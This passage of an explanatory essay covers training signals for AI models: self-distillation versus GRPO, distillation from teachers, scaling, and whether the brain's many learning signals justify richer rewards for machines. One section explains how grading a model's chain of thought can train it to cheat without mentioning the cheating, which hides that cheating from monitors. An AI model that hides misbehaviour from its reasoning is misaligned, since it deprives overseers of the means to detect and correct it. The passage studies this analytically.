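The company also repeated the test with a single mathematics question. After answering it 5,120 times, the student nearly matched its teacher on the AIME. With an outcome reward, a model trained repeatedly on one question often just memorises the answer.

The value of a detailed signal depends on its source. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher's way of thinking is compatible with the student's and the teacher can do something the student has not already learned. It is not enough for the teacher to score higher on tests. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. And a company that trains the world's most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher.

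### A model that teaches itself

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the need for a stronger teacher. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a program to solve a problem.
2. The computer runs the program and returns a message, such as "division by zero" with the number of the line that failed.
3. The same model reads the problem again together with this message, and works out how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer.
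4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards these better-informed ones.

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, then comments that the list should not include n. The model may have given the token that includes n a probability of 0.9 before the comment, and might give it 0.3 afterward. That token's score is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, while the rest of the program's tokens get scores near zero.

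A model with 8 billion weights solved 48.8 per cent of 131 recent programming contest problems after self-distillation, compared with 41.2 per cent after the same number of training steps with GRPO. Self-distillation needs slightly more computation per step, but it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts, so the extra computation can't explain its advantage.

A reward signal can be richer because it carries more information or because it contains more separate numbers, and Hübotter and colleagues also tested the two separately. In one version, they averaged the scores of all the tokens, so each answer got a single number, as in GRPO. That number took account of the error message, and this version beat GRPO. Giving each token its own scores improved the results further.

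In a third experiment, the outside reward again depended only on whether the model's answers were right, but when one attempt at a question succeeded, the model could use it to find the mistakes in the others. In five hours of training on the same hardware, this method, called self-distillation, reached an average of 70.2 per cent on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO. GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons, including both in biology. As with the perturbation methods, better credit assignment inside the learner can make up for part of what a simple reward leaves out.

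Written feedback matters most when every attempt fails. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those attempts, but their error messages can still differ. On programming problems that the original model almost never solved in 64 attempts, self-distillation needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

The method also has weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that existing forms of self-distillation don't guarantee that the reward will rise, and that judging one token at a time can miss the later effects of an early choice. For example, a proof may start with an assumption that looks sensible but makes the proof impossible to finish. The paper proposes a version that takes later tokens into account, and reports that it raises the chance that at least one of the model's attempts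 succeeds, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues had found that ordinary reward training falls behind on that measure.

### The effect on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs of deception or cheating, but basing reward on the reasoning can make it less informative. Suppose a model cheats in ten attempts at a test and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in five of them. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives those five no reward, training favours the five in which the model cheated without mentioning it.

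OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports more generally that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make reasoning much harder to monitor.

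The effect depends on what the signal rewards. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary of each answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward, which did apply to the reasoning, made it easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Self-distillation produces shorter reasoning than GRPO. Its answers were on average less than a third as long, and in one chemistry example it used 764 tokens instead of 5,549. This may be a concern because OpenAI finds that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But GRPO's answer in that example was long mainly because the model kept repeating itself, and cutting repetition need not hide anything from a reader.

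### Whether larger models gain more

The most direct way to test whether larger learners benefit more from a richer signal is to compare signals across model sizes. Hübotter and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion weights. Self-distillation was only slightly better than GRPO for the smaller models but much better for the larger ones. In an older family of models, it beat GRPO at 7 billion weights but did worse at 1.5 billion. Mixing the two signals helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, but slightly hurt the larger ones.

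The bonus for visiting new squares had the opposite effect, helping weak planners and doing nothing for strong ones. The bonus guided the agent's movements, whereas a model has to understand an error message to benefit from it. The researchers therefore expected larger models to gain more, since larger models are generally better at using information in their prompts.

But the experiment does not show that larger models need richer feedback. GRPO alone raised the model with 8 billion weights from 27.9 to 41.2 per cent on the programming problems, so it still learned a lot from a simple reward. Each model was also its own teacher, so size affected both the quality of the teaching and the ability to learn from it. A small model may have gained little for either reason.

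Results with an outside teacher point the other way, if they point anywhere. *DeepSeek-R1* gives AIME scores for models that learned from reward alone and for others that learned from 800,000 examples produced with R1:

| Size of model | Reward only | R1's examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 22.3% | 55.5% | 33.2 points |
| 32 billion weights | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 points |

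The smaller model gained more from the detailed signal. But the two models in the first row started from different versions of Qwen, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The table does show that a small model can learn a lot from a rich signal when a much stronger model provides it.

Simple rewards may work better for larger models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve on the AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. Yet the model in the first row of the table, which had specialised in mathematics, also had only 7 billion weights. Reward training raised its score to 22.3 per cent, while a version with conventional training scored 7.9 per cent. What a model already knows evidently matters as well as its size, as it did for the video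 model on mazes and FlowFree.

To separate these effects, researchers could give students of several sizes the same outside teacher and the same amount of computation, and compare each with a copy trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong. If the larger students still gained more over their copies, their size would be making the richer signal more valuable. To find out whether the larger students needed that signal, researchers would also have to keep training the copies and see whether they caught up.

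## What a fact about the brain can justify in a training objective

Experiments on language models and simulated agents show how particular signals affect the systems tested. Someone who thinks capable machines need many training signals can still point to the brain, which appears to use many and can learn to make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have studied what separates good analogies from bad ones.

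### What makes an analogy a good argument

Someone who argues by analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, gives an example from 1785. Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might also have living creatures.

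Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. Being the same colour and being the same length follow the same logical rules. For example, if A matches B in either respect and B matches C in that respect, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

A closer resemblance can even make the conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to have life then because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold. Animals may likewise learn well in spite of some of their signals, such as a fear that stops them from exploring.

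The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature that one wants to infer, and the second thing must not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, for example. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. (She also required observable similarities, which Bartha rejects because good analogies in mathematics have none.)

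Bartha finds Hesse's causal condition slightly too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. Bartha therefore requires only a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared properties and the predicted one in the first case, reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second, and no critical difference between the two cases.

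Applying these conditions to training signals means asking whether the brain's many signals help explain why it is so capable, and whether machines lack another way to get what those signals provide.

Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea deserves a test. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound with a structure similar to morphine's. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine, so he guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy gave him a reason to run tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people, which established that the drug was an effective painkiller. The study of the brain's training signals fits Kenny Easwaran's observation, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, that people typically use analogies in fields they do not yet understand well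 enough for stronger arguments.

### Four conclusions of different strength

People draw at least four different conclusions from the brain's training signals, and each needs different evidence:

| Inference | Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A learner with these signals can reach this ability | An animal that has both |
| Suggestion | The signals are worth testing in a machine | A reason to think that they help the animal, and no known difference that would stop them from helping the machine |
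| Convergence | The signals are probably a good solution to a problem that animals and machines share | Independent searches that found the same specific solution |
| Necessity | No learner can reach this ability without the signals | A proof, or a reason why every alternative must fail |

The safest conclusion to draw from a fact about the brain is that something is possible, since the brain already does it. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) calls the human brain "the only existing proof" that human-level intelligence is possible. But the brain developed with a body, a childhood and an evolutionary past, so its example does not show that the training signals made a difference. It also does not rule out other routes to the same intelligence. AlphaZero similarly shows that a system can learn chess from results alone, with the help of a simulator.

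A finding about the brain can suggest a training objective only if there is some evidence that the mechanism helps cause learning. Hassabis and his co-authors write that if neuroscientists found a new mechanism to be critical to a mental function, it would be an excellent candidate for use in machines. To show that a training signal is critical, an experimenter could block it and check whether the animal stops learning. A weaker reason may also be enough, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the experiment that tests it.

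Samuel Gershman, who has defended the standard theory of dopamine, recommends looking for algorithms that engineers propose and neuroscientists then find evidence for in the brain. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he writes that such convergence is a good clue that an algorithm is on the right track. He thinks the clue is most useful when existing tests of AI systems cannot distinguish between rival algorithms. He also cautions that the brain may not use every good algorithm, and that those it does use may not work well in machines.

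The value of this clue depends on how easily a match could arise by accident. Suppose an engineer thinks a new method has a 20 per cent chance of being better than its rivals. If brains use 30 per cent of the better methods and 10 per cent of the worse ones, finding the method in the brain raises that chance to 43 per cent. But suppose neuroscientists already know the method, look for it in noisy recordings, and would report a match for 30 per cent of the better methods and 25 per cent of the worse ones. A match then raises the chance only to 23 per cent.

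A claim that something is necessary applies to every possible learner, including those nobody has built, so no number of brains can establish it. Thousands of species have a hypothalamus, but they inherited it from common ancestors, so they are closer to one independent solution than to thousands. Establishing necessity requires evidence like the proof that no Markov reward can express the two-room task, though a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

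### Which way the ideas travelled

Researchers disagree about how often AI has borrowed from the brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues claim that the major leaps in AI each began as an insight from a specific neuroscience finding. Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Even people who want AI to learn from the brain disagree about particular cases. *NeuroAI and Beyond* traces the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind language models, to a principle of the cortex, while Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the transformer owes little to the brain.

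Gershman also doubts the usual history because nobody can find a computational principle in recordings of neurons without first knowing what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists took many of their most useful ideas about what to look for from other fields, such as information theory and statistics.

Gershman's best example is temporal-difference learning. In 1981, Sutton and Barto published a major paper on how animals learn to associate events. They returned to the subject in 1990 with largely the same experimental data, but only the later work used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had developed in between. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they would probably have found the method by 1981. He credits the discovery to their slow progress in working out what problem a reinforcement learner has to solve.

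This shows that the animal data were not enough to produce the method, but they may still have helped. Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines, and researchers with no interest in animals might not have asked the same questions. Their interest also makes the later match with dopamine slightly less impressive as a case of convergence, since a method designed partly to explain animal learning is likely to resemble it. The match is still good evidence because the method came first. TD-Gammon was already playing backgammon extremely well by 1997, when the classic account of dopamine appeared, so neuroscientists learned much more from the dopamine recordings than engineers did.

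The history of experience replay is less clear. Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari system as partly a "digital echo" of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rehearses past experiences. The system learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen. At each step it stored the current screen, its action, the reward and the next screen, and it trained on random samples of 32 steps from its most recent million frames.

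*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) justifies replay on engineering grounds. Replay lets the system learn from the same experience many times. Mixing old and new experiences also helps because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient. A system that learned only from its latest experiences could also get stuck. If it began to prefer moving left, for example, it would see mostly the left side of the screen and learn little about the right.

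They credit experience replay to Long-Ji Lin's research on robots, and none of their 26 references is to neuroscience. According to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021), Lin tested three ways to speed up credit assignment in 1992: replay, learning a model of what actions do, and teaching.

But a list of references is weak evidence of what inspired someone. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that parts of the network that reached human-level performance in these games "were inspired by complementary learning systems theory". On this theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can learn gradually. The Atari system probably used replay both because the engineering technique already existed and because a theory of memory made it look promising.

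In either case, engineers took an idea from the brain and had to test it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) compared replaying experiences at random with favouring those that had large prediction errors, which gave better results in 41 of 49 games. A fact about the brain could not have settled which method was better, because "replay" covers several different processes. Wittkuhn (2021) compares some of them, including replaying a path backwards after reaching a goal, replaying an old task to avoid forgetting it, and replaying single steps at random, as the Atari system did.

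The Atari system, whatever it owed to the brain, also learned from a very simple reward that contained less information than the game's own score. Because scores vary greatly between games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the system could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one. It still beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games.

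Dabney and colleagues took distributional learning from machine learning and then looked for it in mice. Brains and engineers may have converged on the method independently, but the researchers knew what they hoped to find. Engineers could already judge the method by its results, and the recordings from mice mainly helped to explain the brain, which Cheung treats as a separate goal from building more capable machines.

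Convolution has the best claim to have come from neuroscience, because Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 network on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. But Gershman points out an important difference between the network and the recordings. The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded in cats varied in shape and size and responded to regions between 4 and 10 degrees across, whereas a convolutional network uses copies of the same detector everywhere.

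This departure from the brain was useful because it greatly reduced the number of weights to learn. A detector for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights. A network that uses the same detector at 10,000 positions still has 25 weights to learn, while one with a different detector at each position has 250,000. The brain was a good source for the design, but copying it more closely would have made the network much harder to train.

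These four ideas changed how a machine predicted rewards, reused its experience or processed images, but not what it was rewarded for. They are good precedents for borrowing the brain's ways of learning, but not for copying its rewards. The novelty bonus, which resembles animal curiosity and helped some of the simulated agents, is a closer precedent for copying rewards.

### The argument from many signals

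The argument from the brain to machines is usually brief:

1. Human brains use many training signals.
2. Human brains are highly capable.
3. Therefore, highly capable machines need many training signals.

The evidence for the first premise is good if "training signals" includes errors about flavours, actions and movements, but much weaker if it means only separate rewards. Someone who supports the premise with movement errors in the cerebellum and then concludes that machines need a vector reward has changed the meaning of "signals".

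Even if the argument's terms keep one meaning throughout, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same reasoning would imply that highly capable machines need to run on about 20 watts, because human brains are highly capable and run on about 20 watts. Gershman made a similar point when Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence. He unsuccessfully suggested that its directors limit its computers to the power of a light bulb if they really wanted to advance AI inspired by biology.

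To reach the conclusion, the argument needs three more premises:

- The many signals are part of the reason why human brains are so capable.
- Human brains could not have become so capable without them.
- Machines cannot do without anything that human brains could not do without.

The signals are plausibly part of the reason, and Bartha's first condition requires this connection. Some signals clearly help animals learn, but the fruit fly shows that animals with more signals are not reliably more capable.

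The argument fails because it does not establish that brains needed many signals. Existing brains show that evolution used many signals, but not what a brain with fewer signals and a longer childhood could have learned. Even if brains did need many signals, machines might not, because they do not share all the brain's limits.

### A stronger version

A better argument claims less, and names the conditions under which the signals help:

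1. Animals have to learn some skills from few attempts, because mistakes are dangerous and final success is rare or late.
2. Innate signals that arrive along the way help them to do this.
3. Some machines have to learn under the same conditions.
4. These machines have no easier way to get the same guidance.
5. Therefore, similar signals would plausibly help these machines to learn from fewer attempts.

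This version of the argument claims only that richer reward signals help, not that they are needed, and it applies to machines that must learn with few failures rather than to capable machines in general. It supports signals that arrive earlier or carry more information, whether or not they stay separate. For example, a penalty for gripping too hard could help a robot even if its designer added the penalty to a single total reward.

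The experiments on dopamine in rats and songbirds give the second premise some direct support, but how many attempts such signals save is much less certain. The third premise is true of a robot that handles fragile objects without an accurate simulator, but not of a chess program.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and it is where animals and machines are most likely to differ critically. A network trained on thousands of hours of video of people handling glasses may already have learned that a tight grip can break one. Pre-training gives language models the same kind of advantage.

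The argument also makes no claim about the size of the learner, which could affect the gain in either direction.

### An experiment that would test it

Suppose a robot hand has to put wine glasses in a rack, and succeeds if a glass arrives unbroken. Researchers could train four versions of the hand:

- The first gets a reward only when it succeeds.
- The second also gets signals modelled on those of animals, such as a penalty for too much force and a bonus for trying a new grip. Its designer adds them all up into one reward.
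- The third gets the same signals separately, and learns a value for each one.
- The fourth gets rewards that engineers have written without considering animals, such as one for moving a glass closer to the rack. They arrive as often as the animal-like signals.

All four versions should have the same networks, sensors, and number of attempts. If only some of them could feel force, any advantage might come from their sensors rather than their training. The researchers would judge every version by how many glasses arrived unbroken, because a hand could earn its extra rewards without doing the task. To limit the cost, they could run the experiment in a simulator and count the broken glasses as if they were real.

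To test how much size and earlier knowledge matter, researchers could repeat the experiment with networks of three sizes, each with and without earlier training on video. This would make 24 combinations, or 240 runs if each were run ten times to allow for chance.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The animal-like signals reduce the number of attempts, but the version without them catches up later | The signals help, but this task does not require them |
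| Separate signals work better than the same signals added up | Keeping the rewards separate helps |
| The engineers' rewards work just as well | Frequent guidance helps, but copying animals adds nothing |
| The advantage disappears after training on video | Earlier knowledge can replace the signals |
| The advantage grows with the size of the network | Larger learners gain more from the signals |

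Suppose the animal-like signals cut the number of attempts a small network needs to learn a task from 2,000 to 1,000, and the number a large one needs from 1,000 to 500. Both networks save half their attempts, so size makes no difference to the proportion saved. If the large network instead needed only 100 attempts with the signals, it would save 90%, compared with 50% for the small one. But it still wouldn't need the signals, because it could learn the task without them in 1,000 attempts.

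If the version without extra signals never caught up, the researchers could conclude that these networks needed more guidance to learn the task in the time available. The results with the engineers' rewards would then show whether that guidance had to resemble an animal's. To make a claim about all learners, the researchers would still have to explain why no other network, teacher or source of data could replace that guidance.
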